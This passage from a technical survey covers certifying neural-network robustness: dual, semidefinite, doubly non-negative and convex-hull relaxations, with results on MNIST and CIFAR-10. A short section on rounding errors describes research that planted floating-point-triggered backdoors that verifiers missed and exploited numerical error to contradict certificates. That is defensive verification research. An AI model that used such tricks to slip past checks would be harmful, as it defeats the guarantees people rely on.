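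For ten images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, Salman and colleagues searched for the largest certified radius and the smallest radius at which a PGD attack succeeded. On MNIST networks with ordinary or PGD training, the certified radius was 1.5 to 5 times smaller than the PGD radius. On MNIST networks trained on the dual bound, the factor was below 1.5. The experiment used no exact solver, so these factors also include any amount by which PGD overestimated the smallest adversarial radius.

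Loose ranges had the clearest effect in a deep PGD-trained network with nine hidden layers of 500 neurons each. The greedy dual certified an average radius of 0.0208 for this network. Solving the final linear program exactly raised the radius to 0.0220, an increase barely larger than the search's 5% tolerance. Tightening the hidden ranges as well raised it to 0.0285, which still left most of the gap to PGD's estimate of 0.129. In a network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons each, tighter ranges produced no measurable gain.

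Wider networks had smaller certified radii relative to PGD's estimates. For convolutional MNIST networks with ordinary training, the certified radius fell short of PGD's estimate by a median of 53%. This shortfall rose to 60%, 63% and 69% as the layers became two, four and eight times as wide. In networks with random weights, it rose from 62% to 75% when the width increased fourfold. These results fit the earlier argument that width increases the gap relative to the margin.

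On CIFAR-10, training on the dual bound did not consistently reduce the shortfall. The median shortfall was between 32% and 43% for networks trained on the dual bound, and between 25% and 43% for PGD-trained ones. One possible reason is that a network trained to be easy to certify at one radius may not be easy to certify at two or three times that radius. The search went well beyond the training radius of 8/255 (about 0.031), and the average certified radii of the networks trained on the dual bound were between 0.049 and 0.087.

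According to the survey *SoK* (2020), unless P = NP, no polynomial-time verifier can guarantee a constant fraction of the radius that a complete verifier certifies across all networks.

### Larger networks and l2 perturbations

More recent measurements show much larger differences under l2 perturbations. *SDP-CROWN* (Chiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested several verifiers on the first 200 test images of MNIST and CIFAR-10. α-CROWN is a backward pass with optimised slopes, and β-CROWN adds splitting on unstable neurons. A simpler method multiplies the Lipschitz constants of all layers, which limit how fast each layer's output can change with its input. The table gives PGD's upper limit on robust accuracy and the percentage of images each verifier certified.

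| Network | l2 radius | PGD | SDP-CROWN | Lipschitz product | β-CROWN | α-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 1 | 54 | 32.5 | 29 | 36 | 1.5 |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-B | 24/255 | 59.5 | 49.5 | 33 | 3 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-C | 24/255 | 47 | 42.5 | 36.5 | 35.5 | 24.5 |
| CIFAR-10, ConvLarge | 8/255 | 72.5 | 63.5 | 47.5 | 5 | 2.5 |

On the fully connected MNIST network, Chiu and colleagues could also run the optimal layer-wise relaxation and a full semidefinite relaxation, which constrains products of the network's variables. The layer-wise relaxation certified 9% of the images, and the semidefinite relaxation certified 53%. PGD gives an upper bound of 54%, so the true robust accuracy is between 53% and 54%, a range found without an exact solver. The duality gap of the layer-wise relaxation therefore accounts for at least 44 of the 45 points between its result and PGD's.

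ConvLarge has about 65,000 neurons and 2.47 million parameters, too many for either of those relaxations. Its true robust accuracy is between 63.5% and 72.5%, so the accuracy certified by α-CROWN is at least 61 percentage points too low. Without the optimal layer-wise relaxation, there is no way to tell how much of this difference comes from the gap and how much from the solver's shortfall.

The small network shows why l2 perturbations cause extra trouble. If its inputs range over a disc of radius 1, the pre-activations (z₁, z₂) fill a disc of radius √2. Each one has the range [−√2, √2], and the layer-wise dual builds its triangles as if the pair could be anywhere in the square with those sides. The upper edges are (z + √2)/2, which gives the relaxed margin

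2.5 − (z₁ + z₂)/2 − √2 = 2.5 − x₁ − √2.

The linear bound has a minimum of about 0.09 over the disc, but the true minimum is 0.5, at (1, 0). The corner (√2, √2) of the square is √2 times as far from the centre as the farthest point the pre-activations can reach. With n neurons, this factor can be √n. Chiu and colleagues keep the slopes of the linear bound but compute its constant term over the ball instead of the box. In the small network, this reduces the constant subtracted from √2 to 1 and raises the bound to exactly 0.5.

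These results may not carry over to ordinary networks. Chiu and colleagues retrained all their models to have small Lipschitz constants, because otherwise hardly any certificates would have been possible at these radii. The retraining also helps explain why multiplying the layers' Lipschitz constants, which takes about a second, beat β-CROWN on the three CIFAR-10 networks shown.

PGD's upper bound on robust accuracy can also be too high under l2 perturbations. *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (2019) compared PGD with a different attack on an MNIST classifier trained against l-infinity perturbations. PGD's upper bound on l2 robust accuracy was more than 22 percentage points higher than the other attack's. Without a stronger attack, one might have attributed all of that difference to the certifier.

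### Reading a failed certificate

A bound of zero or less proves nothing about the network unless someone also finds a real input whose margin is zero or less. On the PGD-trained MNIST network with radius 0.1, the greedy dual failed to certify 71.34% of the test images. The exact solver's proofs imply that the network was robust on more than half of these images (at least 36.97 of the 71.34 percentage points).

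A failure shows that a counterexample exists if the verifier is complete and has finished its search, but not if it stopped at its time limit. The size of a negative bound does not show how vulnerable the network is, because an input with a slightly negative bound may have a counterexample while one with a very negative bound may be robust.

The relaxation's solution can help settle an open case because it includes an input on which one can run the real network and compute the margin. In the small network with l-infinity radius 1, the relaxed solution has x₁ = 1. The real margin there is 0.5, so this input is not a counterexample. If the constant in the correct class's score were 1.9 instead of 2.5, the bound would be −1.1 and the real margin at x₁ = 1 would be −0.1, so the same input would be a counterexample.

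This check also limits the size of the gap. Let x̂ be the input from the relaxed solution. Since p* cannot exceed the real margin at x̂,

p* − d* ≤ margin(x̂) − d*.

For the small network, this gives a limit of 0.5 − (−0.5) = 1, which is the true gap. If the limit is small, a better relaxation cannot raise the bound by much, and searching for a counterexample becomes more promising.

The relaxed solution can also miss a counterexample that exists. Take the three-neuron network f(x) = ReLU(−x) on [−1, 1], and let the margin be

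f(x) − x/4 + 1/8.

The linear term does not affect the relaxation, since a neuron that is always on can compute it. The relaxed margin has its minimum of −3/8 at x = 0, where the real margin is 1/8. But the real margin at x = 1 is −1/8, so the input is not robust. An attack that starts from x = 0 and steps in the direction that lowers the margin reaches this counterexample. The relaxed solution is therefore worth using as a starting point for PGD, not only as a candidate counterexample.

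*Fast SDP certification of neural networks* (Boyer, Rambour and colleagues, 2026) points out that certification gets harder as the number of classes grows, because the lowest margin is taken over more rival classes. Certifying a CIFAR-100 image requires 99 positive margins, one for each other class.

### Certified accuracy as a measure

Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that a network classifies correctly and a verifier certifies at a stated radius. It equals the true robust accuracy minus the share of inputs that are robust but not certified. A difference in certified accuracy between two models may come from either term.

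For the MNIST networks with two hidden layers, at radius 0.1, the greedy dual gives a certified accuracy of 28.66% for the PGD-trained network and 81.68% for the one trained on the dual bound, a difference of 53 points. The exact solver shows that the difference in true robust accuracy is between 1.80 and 19.92 points. The network trained on the dual bound is therefore more robust, but most of the 53-point difference arises because it is easier to certify.

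A loose verifier can rank two networks in the wrong order. In the experiments by Chiu and colleagues, α-CROWN certified 24.5% of 200 images for CNN-C and none for CNN-B. But SDP-CROWN certified 49.5% for CNN-B, and PGD showed that CNN-C is robust on at most 47%. CNN-B is therefore more robust than CNN-C on these images, although α-CROWN and β-CROWN both certify far fewer images for it.

Changing the relaxation can raise or lower the number of images certified for an unchanged network. Boyer and colleagues introduced a semidefinite relaxation that handles all rival classes in one problem. On the fully connected MNIST network 9x100, it certified 25 of 96 images, while an earlier relaxation that treats each rival class separately certified 41. On the wider network 9x200, the new relaxation certified 71 of 100 images and the earlier one 56.

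*Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) describes a related problem, in which models trained with one robustness method do poorly under a verifier that does not match that method. It also proposes combining verifiers, so that a fast one handles the easy inputs and a tighter one handles the rest. As long as every verifier is sound, a certificate from any of them is valid, and adding a verifier can raise certified accuracy toward robust accuracy but cannot lower it.

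Comparisons between models are safer when they report both the certified accuracy from the tightest available verifier and the accuracy under a strong attack. If one model's certified accuracy exceeds another's accuracy under attack, as with CNN-B and CNN-C, the first is more robust on those inputs. If the models' intervals between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack overlap, these results don't establish which model is more robust.

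### Rounding errors

Weak duality holds for real numbers, but computers use floating-point numbers, which have limited precision. A rounding error in the verifier can push a bound above p*, and a negative bound may then appear positive. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) used rounding errors to find inputs that contradict a complete verifier's robustness claims for an existing network, and to construct networks for which an incomplete verifier gives wrong results.

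*A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) gives a simple example. A network with two tiny weights computes the scores wx and −wx, so its prediction changes when x crosses zero. An existing certifier rounded the Lipschitz constant of the margin down to 0, which would mean no change to the input could alter the margin. A certifier with a machine-checked proof of correctness instead computed a safe limit of about 7.3 × 10⁻¹².

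Dual certifiers need fairly little extra computation to guard against their own rounding errors. Every choice of multipliers gives a valid bound, so errors made while searching for them don't make the bound invalid. Only the pre-activation bounds and the final evaluation of g need controlled rounding, for example always rounding lower limits down and upper limits up.

The network itself also runs in floating-point arithmetic, so it computes a slightly different function from the one in the proof. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) argues that this difference can be exploited. In double precision, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ equals 0 if the computer works from left to right, because 2⁵³ + 1 rounds back to 2⁵³, but it equals 1 if the computer subtracts first. A neuron built on such a sum can switch on hidden behaviour only on machines that use a particular precision or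 order of additions. Every verifier tested in the paper missed at least two of the planted backdoors.

The tests show that a certificate for the real-number network need not hold for the program that actually runs. They do not measure how often rounding invalidates certificates for ordinary networks, because an attacker designed the networks tested. Szász and colleagues prove that interval arithmetic bounds hold for the running program if the order of additions is fixed and known and the verifier uses the same order, precision and rounding. This guarantee does not hold in general on the many machines that add numbers in parallel, in an order that varies from run to run.

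## Duals of quadratic formulations of the network

The layer-wise dual attaches multipliers to equations that are linear in y and ReLU(z), and on the three-neuron network it cannot give a bound better than −1/2. Describing each ReLU by quadratic constraints leaves the network and its minimum margin unchanged, but it adds products of variables to the Lagrangian, which changes the dual problem and its gap.

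### ReLU as a quadratic equation

An activation y equals ReLU(z) exactly when

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z and y(y − z) = 0.

The equation holds only when y = 0 or y = z, and the inequalities require y to be the larger of the two. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples*, used this description to certify networks of any depth. They also wrote the limits on each input and activation as quadratic constraints, since l ≤ x ≤ u holds exactly when x² ≤ (l + u)x − lu.

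With a multiplier on every constraint, the Lagrangian is a quadratic function of the vector v of all variables. It equals (1, v)ᵀS(1, v), where S is a symmetric matrix whose entries depend linearly on the multipliers. Subtracting a number t from the top-left entry of S subtracts t from the Lagrangian, so the Lagrangian is at least t everywhere exactly when the resulting matrix is positive semidefinite (has no negative eigenvalue). The dual value d* is the largest t that some choice of multipliers allows, and finding it means solving a semidefinite program.

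The dual of this program is known as Shor's relaxation. Its variable is a symmetric matrix P with one row and column for the constant 1 and one for each variable of the network. The entry ⟨ab⟩ stands for the product ab, and ⟨a⟩ stands for a itself. Every quadratic constraint becomes linear in these entries. For example, y² = yz becomes ⟨y²⟩ = ⟨yz⟩. If the entries were true products, P would have rank one. The relaxation drops this requirement but still requires P to be positive semidefinite with 1 in its top-left corner.

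Azuma, Kim and Yamashita (2025) set out this pair of programs in *Tight Semidefinite Relaxations for Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks* and note that the two values are equal if both programs have optimal solutions and the optimal multipliers form a bounded set. DeepSDP, a verifier that Fazlyab and colleagues derived from the S-lemma, fits this scheme because it is the dual of a semidefinite relaxation of a quadratic problem.

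Any such matrix P contains the averages of products over some mixture of points. The relaxed adversary therefore still mixes points, as in the layer-wise dual. The equations on products must now also hold on average, but the points no longer have to lie on the graphs of the activations.

### The small networks under the quadratic dual

Raghunathan and colleagues illustrate their relaxation with the same two neurons as the two-input network, z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂. The margin is 2.5 − y₁ − y₂, its true minimum is 0.5, and the layer-wise dual gives −0.5. For the quadratic dual, put a multiplier of 1/√2 on each ReLU equation, 1/2 + 1/(2√2) on x₁² ≤ 1 and 1/(2√2) on x₂² ≤ 1. The Lagrangian is then

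1.5 − √2 + (y₁ − z₁/2 − 1/√2)²/√2 + (y₂ − z₂/2 − 1/√2)²/√2 + (x₁ − 1)²/2.

The squares are never negative, so the margin is at least 1.5 − √2, or about 0.086. This bound certifies an input that the layer-wise dual cannot. No other multipliers give a better bound, because an equal mixture of the inputs (1, 1) and (1, −1), with yᵢ = zᵢ/2 + 1/√2 at both, satisfies every constraint on average and has exactly this average margin. The gap falls from 1 to about 0.41.

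On the three-neuron network, with margin y₁ + y₂ − y₃, the quadratic dual gains nothing. The following matrix satisfies all the constraints of Shor's relaxation:

| | 1 | x | y₁ | y₂ | y₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| x | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| y₁ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| y₂ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| y₃ | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |

Its margin is 0 + 0 − 1/2 = −1/2. With suitable multipliers, the Lagrangian equals (y₃ − x/2 − 1/2)² − 1/2, so the semidefinite bound is exactly −1/2.

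The matrix comes from an equal mixture of two points. At the first, x = 1, y₃ = 1 and y₁ = 0, although the first and third neurons receive the same input. At the second, x = −1 and all three activations are 0, although the second neuron should output 1. Each point violates one of the inequalities y ≥ z, but their average satisfies them all.

For a single ReLU, the semidefinite relaxation can be looser than the triangle, as Raghunathan and colleagues point out. If z ranges over [l, u] and averages 0, the triangle allows an average activation of up to |l|u/(u − l), while the semidefinite relaxation allows up to √(|l|u)/2. These bounds are equal when the range is centred on zero, but on [−0.02, 0.18] the triangle's is 0.018 and the semidefinite relaxation's is 0.03. The semidefinite relaxation is also inexact for a neuron that is always on. If z ranges over [1, 3] and averages 2, it allows an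 average activation of up to 2.12 instead of 2.

Boyer and colleagues therefore add the upper edge of each triangle as a constraint and remove stable neurons from the problem. Neither change helps with the three-neuron network, because the matrix above already satisfies the triangle constraints and no neuron is stable.

### Random and trained networks

The two-input example extends to wide networks. Raghunathan and colleagues take d inputs in [−1, 1] and m hidden neurons, and set every weight to 1 or −1 at random. The margin is a constant minus the sum of the activations, so the bound depends on how large a sum each relaxation allows. When all inputs are 0, each neuron's triangle allows an activation of up to d/2, so the layer-wise relaxation allows a sum of at least md/2.

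For the semidefinite relaxation, let Y be the sum of the entries ⟨yᵢ²⟩. The ReLU equations make Y equal to the sum of the ⟨yᵢzᵢ⟩, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

Y ≤ ‖W‖ · √d · √Y,

where ‖W‖ is the largest factor by which the weight matrix can stretch a vector. Hence √Y ≤ ‖W‖√d, and the sum of the activations is at most √m · √Y ≤ ‖W‖√(md). For random signs, ‖W‖ is of order √m + √d with high probability, so the sum is at most of order m√d + d√m.

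With as many neurons as inputs, the layer-wise relaxation allows a sum of order d² and the semidefinite relaxation a sum of order d^1.5, so the layer-wise bound is larger by a factor that grows like √d. For large d, a randomly chosen corner of the box gives a sum of about 0.4m√d. If m is at least d, the semidefinite bound is therefore within a constant factor of the true maximum, however large the network.

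Raghunathan and colleagues also tested both relaxations on 1,000 MNIST images with an l-infinity radius of 0.1. The table gives the percentage of images that PGD attacked successfully and the percentage that each relaxation failed to certify.

| Network | PGD | Semidefinite | Layer-wise |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer, trained on a gradient bound | 15 | 20 | 97 |
| One hidden layer, trained on Wong and Kolter's dual bound | 18 | 20 | 22 |
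| Three hidden layers, trained against PGD | 9 | 18 | 100 |

The semidefinite relaxation did better even on the network trained for the layer-wise bound, although only by two points. The last row exaggerates the weakness of the layer-wise relaxation, because both methods used interval arithmetic for the hidden ranges. Salman and colleagues' optimal layer-wise relaxation did much better on a smaller PGD-trained network at the same radius. The semidefinite relaxation also needs the hidden ranges, and it failed on more than 90% of images without constraints on the size of hidden activations.

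Some of the images that the semidefinite relaxation did not certify may have real counterexamples. PGD found an average margin of 1.2 on the uncertified images, compared with 4.5 on the certified ones. On a four-core processor, the semidefinite relaxation took about 25 minutes per image and the layer-wise relaxation took about 5 minutes.

### When the semidefinite relaxation is exact

Shor's relaxation has no gap if its solution has rank one, because the entries of P are then true products. *On the Tightness of Semidefinite Relaxations for Certifying Robustness to Adversarial Examples* (Zhang, 2020) works out when this happens for a problem related to certification, which is to find the smallest l2 change to an input that brings the last hidden layer's activations within a distance ρ of a chosen target. As the target moves away and ρ grows without limit, the ball around the target becomes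 a half-space, and the problem turns into finding the smallest change that makes the margin zero or negative.

Zhang treats the entries of P as dot products between vectors, with one vector for each variable and a unit vector e for the constant 1. A solution is exact when every vector is parallel to e. The relaxation can have a lower value when some vectors are not parallel to e, and Zhang analyses when this happens.

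For one neuron, suppose the original input is −1 and the target activation is 1. If ρ is below 1, the nearest input that works is 1 − ρ, so the true distance is 2 − ρ. The relaxation is exact for ρ below 1/2 and for ρ of at least 1, where the original input already meets the requirement. In between, it is loose. At ρ = 0.75, it gives about 1.15, while the true distance is 1.25.

For a full hidden layer, Zhang proves exactness if ρ is small compared with the smallest target activation and the original pre-activations are not too far from the target. The proof also requires WWᵀ to be invertible, which is possible only if the layer has no more neurons than inputs and no two neurons are duplicates. The three-neuron network has only one input, so this result does not apply to it.

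Adding a second layer can make the relaxation loose even if the layer doesn't change the network's output. ReLU(ReLU(x)) equals ReLU(x), but the quadratic formulation gives the second ReLU its own variable and equation. In the one-neuron example with ρ = 0.25, the relaxation gives the exact distance of 1.75 for ReLU(x) but about 1.69 for ReLU(ReLU(x)). The target ball places a convex constraint directly on the output of the last ReLU. The constraint this implies one layer earlier is hyperbola-shaped, and there the relaxation can reach a smaller distance by turning its vectors away from e.

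Zhang's experiments on a convolutional MNIST network show the same contrast. The relaxation was exact in all 1,000 instances that involved only the first layer and in none that involved two or more layers. These results are encouraging for shallow networks but do not carry over directly to the margin. Zhang describes the relaxation of the original attack problem as often loose in practice.

Azuma and colleagues give conditions under which DeepSDP is exact for networks with one hidden layer. For a box of inputs, their result reduces the problem to single neurons only if the weight matrix is diagonal. Each neuron then depends on one input, so the neurons do not interact.

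### An exact convex formulation

The mixture that makes Shor's relaxation fail on the three-neuron network contains a point with x = 1 and y₁ = 0. The amount by which a ReLU's output exceeds its input is r = y − z. A ReLU satisfies y ≥ 0, r ≥ 0 and yr = 0, but at this point r₁ = −1. If y and r were non-negative at every point of the mixture, an average ⟨yr⟩ of zero would mean that yr = 0 at every point, so every activation would be correct.

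Brown, Schmerling and colleagues (2022) turn this observation into an exact convex formulation in *A Unified View of SDP-based Neural Network Verification through Completely Positive Programming*. A matrix is completely positive if it is a sum of matrices wwᵀ, where each vector w has only non-negative entries. The formulation requires P to be completely positive. P has rows for the constant 1, both parts y and r of every neuron, and slack variables that turn the input limits into equations.

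The layer equations must also hold at every point of the mixture, not just on average. For each linear equation a·v = b, Brown and colleagues therefore add a second constraint that sets the average of (a·v)² to b². The average of (a·v − b)² is then b² − 2b² + b² = 0, and because a square is never negative, a·v = b at every point. With both kinds of constraint, every point in the mixture is a real run of the network on an allowed input. The average margin therefore cannot fall below p*, so the gap is zero.

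Certification remains NP-hard even though it has a convex formulation with zero gap, because convex problems can still be hard to solve. The objective and all the equations here are linear, and all the difficulty comes from the set of completely positive matrices. Even deciding whether a given matrix belongs to this set is NP-hard. Brown and colleagues also show that dropping any of their constraints misrepresents the network.

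### The doubly non-negative relaxation

The formulation becomes tractable if P only has to be positive semidefinite with no negative entries. This doubly non-negative relaxation is the first level of a hierarchy by Parrilo. Higher levels approximate the completely positive matrices more closely but require more computation. Up to size 4 × 4, every doubly non-negative matrix is completely positive. For larger matrices, the points of the mixture may have negative coordinates even though the averages of the products of their coordinates are all non-negative.

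On the three-neuron network, the relaxation closes the gap. The first and third neurons have the same input x, so r₁ = y₁ − x and r₃ = y₃ − x. Requiring the products y₃r₁ and y₁r₃ to be non-negative gives

⟨y₁y₃⟩ ≥ ⟨xy₃⟩ and ⟨y₁y₃⟩ ≥ ⟨xy₁⟩.

The ReLU equations say that ⟨y₁²⟩ = ⟨xy₁⟩ and ⟨y₃²⟩ = ⟨xy₃⟩. The average of (y₁ − y₃)² is therefore

⟨xy₁⟩ + ⟨xy₃⟩ − 2⟨y₁y₃⟩ ≤ 0.

An average of squares cannot be negative, so this one is zero, and the two neurons have the same value at every point of the mixture. The margin reduces to ⟨y₂⟩, which is at least 0, and the bound equals p*. The matrix that gave −1/2 violates the first of these constraints, because its ⟨y₁y₃⟩ is 0 but its ⟨xy₃⟩ is 1/2.

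Like z² = 0 in the one-variable example, the new constraints are redundant in the original problem but exclude mixtures. They also link neurons within a layer, which the triangles cannot do.

Zhang, Papalia and colleagues (2026), in *(DNN)²*, measured how often the doubly non-negative relaxation is exact. They used networks with two inputs and random weights and biases between −1 and 1, and varied either the width of a single hidden layer or the number of four-neuron hidden layers. For each configuration, they generated 100 networks and found the true minimum with a mixed-integer solver. The relaxation was exact in all but 2 instances. The basic semidefinite bounds became looser as the networks grew wider and deeper.

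Zhang and colleagues leave open whether the relaxation is exact as often on larger, trained networks, such as image classifiers, as it is with two inputs and a few random neurons. No general theorem can guarantee this, since a semidefinite program takes polynomial time to solve to any given accuracy and certification is NP-hard.

### Low-rank solvers

All these relaxations require a lot of computation because of the matrix P. An MNIST classifier with just 200 ReLUs needs a matrix with nearly 1,000 rows, or about a million entries. *Tight Certification of Adversarially Trained Neural Networks via Nonconvex Low-Rank Semidefinite Relaxations* (Chiu and Zhang, 2023) reports that this is already close to the limit of standard solvers, whose worst-case running time grows with the sixth power of the number of rows.

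Chiu and Zhang use the Burer-Monteiro factorisation P = UUᵀ, where U has as many rows as P but only a few columns. This greatly reduces the number of variables and ensures that P is positive semidefinite. However, the problem in U is not convex, so a solver may stop at a local minimum. The value there is not a safe bound because it could lie above p*.

The solver's multipliers provide one instead. Limiting the rank of P does not change the Lagrangian dual, so any multipliers from the low-rank problem also give a bound in the original one. Let S be the matrix of the Lagrangian after subtracting t from its top-left entry, and let R² be at least the squared length of (1, v) for every real run of the network. If σ is the smallest eigenvalue of S, the margin is at least

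t + R² · min(0, σ).

When σ is zero or positive, the bound is t. A small negative σ, which numerical error can easily produce, lowers the bound only a little. If σ is too negative, Chiu and Zhang add a column to U and use the corresponding eigenvector as a direction in which the solver can improve its solution.

In their experiments, ten columns were enough to reduce the difference between the low-rank problem and the dual bound to about 10⁻⁸. A guarantee for every case may require a number of columns that grows as the square root of the number of neurons. The guarantee also assumes that the solver does not stop where a pre-activation is exactly zero.

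Chiu and Zhang tested the method on MNIST networks with two hidden layers of 100 neurons each, taken from Salman and colleagues' experiments. The table shows how many of 1,000 correctly classified images each method certified under l2 perturbations, and the average time per image. The branch-and-bound verifier is α,β-CROWN, with a time limit of 300 seconds.

| Training, l2 radius | PGD: at most | Low-rank semidefinite | Branch and bound | Optimal layer-wise |
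|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 1.0 | 774 | 762 (47 s) | 672 (24 s) | 209 (8 s) |
| PGD, 1.5 | 471 | 411 (56 s) | 248 (138 s) | 11 (11 s) |
| Dual bound, 1.0 | 755 | 730 (218 s) | 641 (10 s) | 411 (16 s) |
| Ordinary, 0.7 | 485 | 381 (156 s) | 124 (253 s) | 37 (19 s) |

For the PGD-trained network at radius 1.0, only 12 images remain undecided. The semidefinite results in the table use the same pre-activation bounds as the optimal layer-wise relaxation. Without these bounds, the count for the ordinary network at radius 0.7 drops from 381 to 187. The comparison also favours the semidefinite method because layer-wise triangle relaxations are weakest under l2 perturbations.

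Zhang and colleagues apply the same factorisation, with two columns, to the doubly non-negative relaxation. Their solver reached the relaxation's optimum in 84 to 100% of queries, depending on the configuration. Confirming optimality is harder than for the basic relaxation because many non-negativity constraints hold with equality at once. The multipliers at a solution are therefore not unique, and those the solver returns may fail to prove optimality even when others would.

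They therefore search for valid multipliers that make the smallest eigenvalue as large as possible. In their tests, this procedure never accepted a suboptimal solution, but in 0.075% of queries it timed out even though the solution matched the true minimum.

That search is a semidefinite program of the same size as the original, so the full method does not yet scale. The low-rank solve alone scales much better. On a toy network with k hidden layers of k neurons each, its running time grew far more slowly than that of a standard solver, which ran out of memory at k = 11. All weights in this network were 1 and the input could not vary, so the test measures only running time.

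### Smaller matrices and fewer problems

Boyer and colleagues reduce the computation in other ways. They replace P with a smaller matrix for each pair of consecutive layers and require these matrices to agree where they overlap. This is possible because the constraints of the basic relaxation only involve products of variables from the same layer or from neighbouring layers. The smaller matrices have no entries for products between non-neighbouring layers, so the relaxation can no longer include constraints on those products.

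Boyer and colleagues tighten the bound by multiplying pairs of valid linear inequalities, such as the limits on two neurons, and requiring the products to be non-negative. The doubly non-negative relaxation does the same for all pairs of its variables at once. Boyer and colleagues use a heuristic to choose which of the possible products to include.

To cover all rival classes in one problem, they introduce a variable βⱼ for each rival j, where exactly one βⱼ is 1 and the rest are 0. The objective is the correct score minus the sum of βⱼ times the score of class j, so minimising it also selects the rival with the highest score relative to the correct class. The relaxation lets βⱼ take fractional values, which adds another source of looseness, and they limit this with further constraints on the products of βⱼ with the scores.

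### One multiplier for a ball

For l2 perturbations, Chiu and colleagues avoid large matrices altogether. SDP-CROWN only has to recompute the constant term of the linear bound from a backward pass. Suppose the pre-activations z of a layer lie in a ball of radius r around z̄, and the margin depends on them through Σ cᵢReLU(zᵢ). For given slopes gᵢ, the best constant is the minimum over the ball of

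Σ (cᵢReLU(zᵢ) − gᵢzᵢ).

Attach a multiplier λ/2 to the constraint ‖z − z̄‖² ≤ r². The Lagrangian then splits into one problem per neuron, and each is a simple quadratic for positive zᵢ and another for negative zᵢ. Minimising them gives the constant

−(λ/2)(r² − ‖z̄‖²) − Σ φᵢ²/(2λ), where φᵢ = min(cᵢ − gᵢ − λz̄ᵢ, gᵢ + λz̄ᵢ, 0).

Chiu and colleagues derive this formula from a semidefinite relaxation with a 3 × 3 matrix for each neuron. The formula is valid for every λ > 0, so the method adds just one parameter per layer to those that a backward pass already optimises.

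If the ball is centred on zero, the best λ makes the constant equal to −r‖φ‖₂, the exact minimum over the ball. The triangles over the surrounding box give −r Σᵢ|φᵢ|, which can be √n times as large in magnitude. The improvement has no such formula for other centres or for several layers.

On a small convolutional MNIST network with an l2 radius of 0.3, SDP-CROWN certified 81.5% of 200 images, taking 12 seconds per image. PGD attacks gave an upper bound of 84.5% on the share that any verifier could certify. β-CROWN certified 16%, and the optimal layer-wise relaxation certified 10% and took 0.6 hours per image. On ConvLarge, the largest CIFAR-10 network, SDP-CROWN took 73 seconds per image and β-CROWN took 289.

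The full semidefinite relaxation is still tighter when there is enough compute to solve it. On the fully connected MNIST network, it certified 53% of the images, but Chiu and Zhang's low-rank solver took 0.3 hours per image, compared with 2.5 seconds for SDP-CROWN. GCP-CROWN, a branch-and-bound verifier with cutting planes, certified 41% in 173 seconds. SDP-CROWN's advantage is limited to l2 perturbations, because under l-infinity perturbations the input set is already a box.

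## Relaxing several neurons or layers together

The doubly non-negative relaxation closes the gap of the three-neuron network f(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) − ReLU(x) by forcing the outputs of the first and third neurons, y₁ and y₃, to be equal. Linear constraints can do the same without a matrix of products. The equation y₁ = y₃ is linear and holds for every input, so it also holds throughout the joint convex hull of the three neurons, where the minimum margin is the true minimum, 0.

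With one hidden layer, the joint convex hull of all the neurons gives the exact minimum margin, since the margin is linear in the activations. But finding that minimum is the original certification problem, and the hull may need exponentially many inequalities. Practical methods therefore take the hull of fewer neurons at a time, such as one neuron with all its inputs or a few neurons from the same layer.

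### One neuron and all its inputs

The triangle treats a neuron's output as a function of a single number, the pre-activation z = w·x + b. Anderson and colleagues instead described the convex hull of y = ReLU(w·x + b) over a box of inputs x, which in a deep network are the activations of the previous layer.

Write sᵢ = wᵢxᵢ for the contribution of input i to z, and let it range over [Lᵢ, Uᵢ]. Every point of the hull is a mixture of real runs. Let a be the share of the mixture in which the neuron is on, which corresponds to the relaxed on/off variable of the mixed-integer program. The runs with the neuron off add nothing to y, so y equals ab plus whatever the inputs contribute in the other runs. For input i, this is at most aUᵢ. It is also at most sᵢ − (1 − a)Lᵢ, because the runs with the neuron off account for at least (1 − a)Lᵢ of the average contribution sᵢ. Hence

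y ≤ ab + Σ min(aUᵢ, sᵢ − (1 − a)Lᵢ).

Choosing one of the two terms for each of n inputs gives 2ⁿ linear inequalities. The tightest inequality at a given point uses the smaller term for every input, so a solver can find it in time proportional to n.

Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues (2020), in *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited*, removed the extra variable a. For a set I of inputs, let

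ℓ(I) = b + (sum of Lᵢ over the inputs in I) + (sum of Uᵢ over the others),

which is the pre-activation when the inputs in I contribute as little as possible and the rest as much as possible. The upper boundary of the hull is then

y ≤ Σ (sᵢ − Lᵢ) + ℓ(I) · (sₕ − Lₕ)/(Uₕ − Lₕ),

where the sum runs over I. There is one such inequality for every set I and input h such that ℓ(I) ≥ 0 but adding h to I makes ℓ negative. Together with y ≥ 0, y ≥ z and the limits on the inputs, these inequalities describe the hull exactly. A neuron with ten inputs can have up to 1,260 of them, and one with 100 inputs about 5 × 10³⁰.

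An algorithm can find the tightest inequality at a point by ranking the inputs by how far up its range each contribution lies, (sᵢ − Lᵢ)/(Uᵢ − Lᵢ). Starting with the lowest, it adds inputs to I as long as ℓ(I) stays non-negative. The input that would make ℓ(I) negative is h. Sorting takes about n log n steps, but Tjandraatmadja and colleagues give a version whose number of steps is proportional to n. A linear-programming solver can therefore start with the triangles and add an inequality only when its current solution violates one.

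In the network with two inputs, the neurons are ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and the margin is 2.5 − y₁ − y₂. The upper boundaries of the two hulls are

y₁ ≤ 1 + x₁, y₁ ≤ 1 + x₂, y₂ ≤ 1 + x₁ and y₂ ≤ 1 − x₂.

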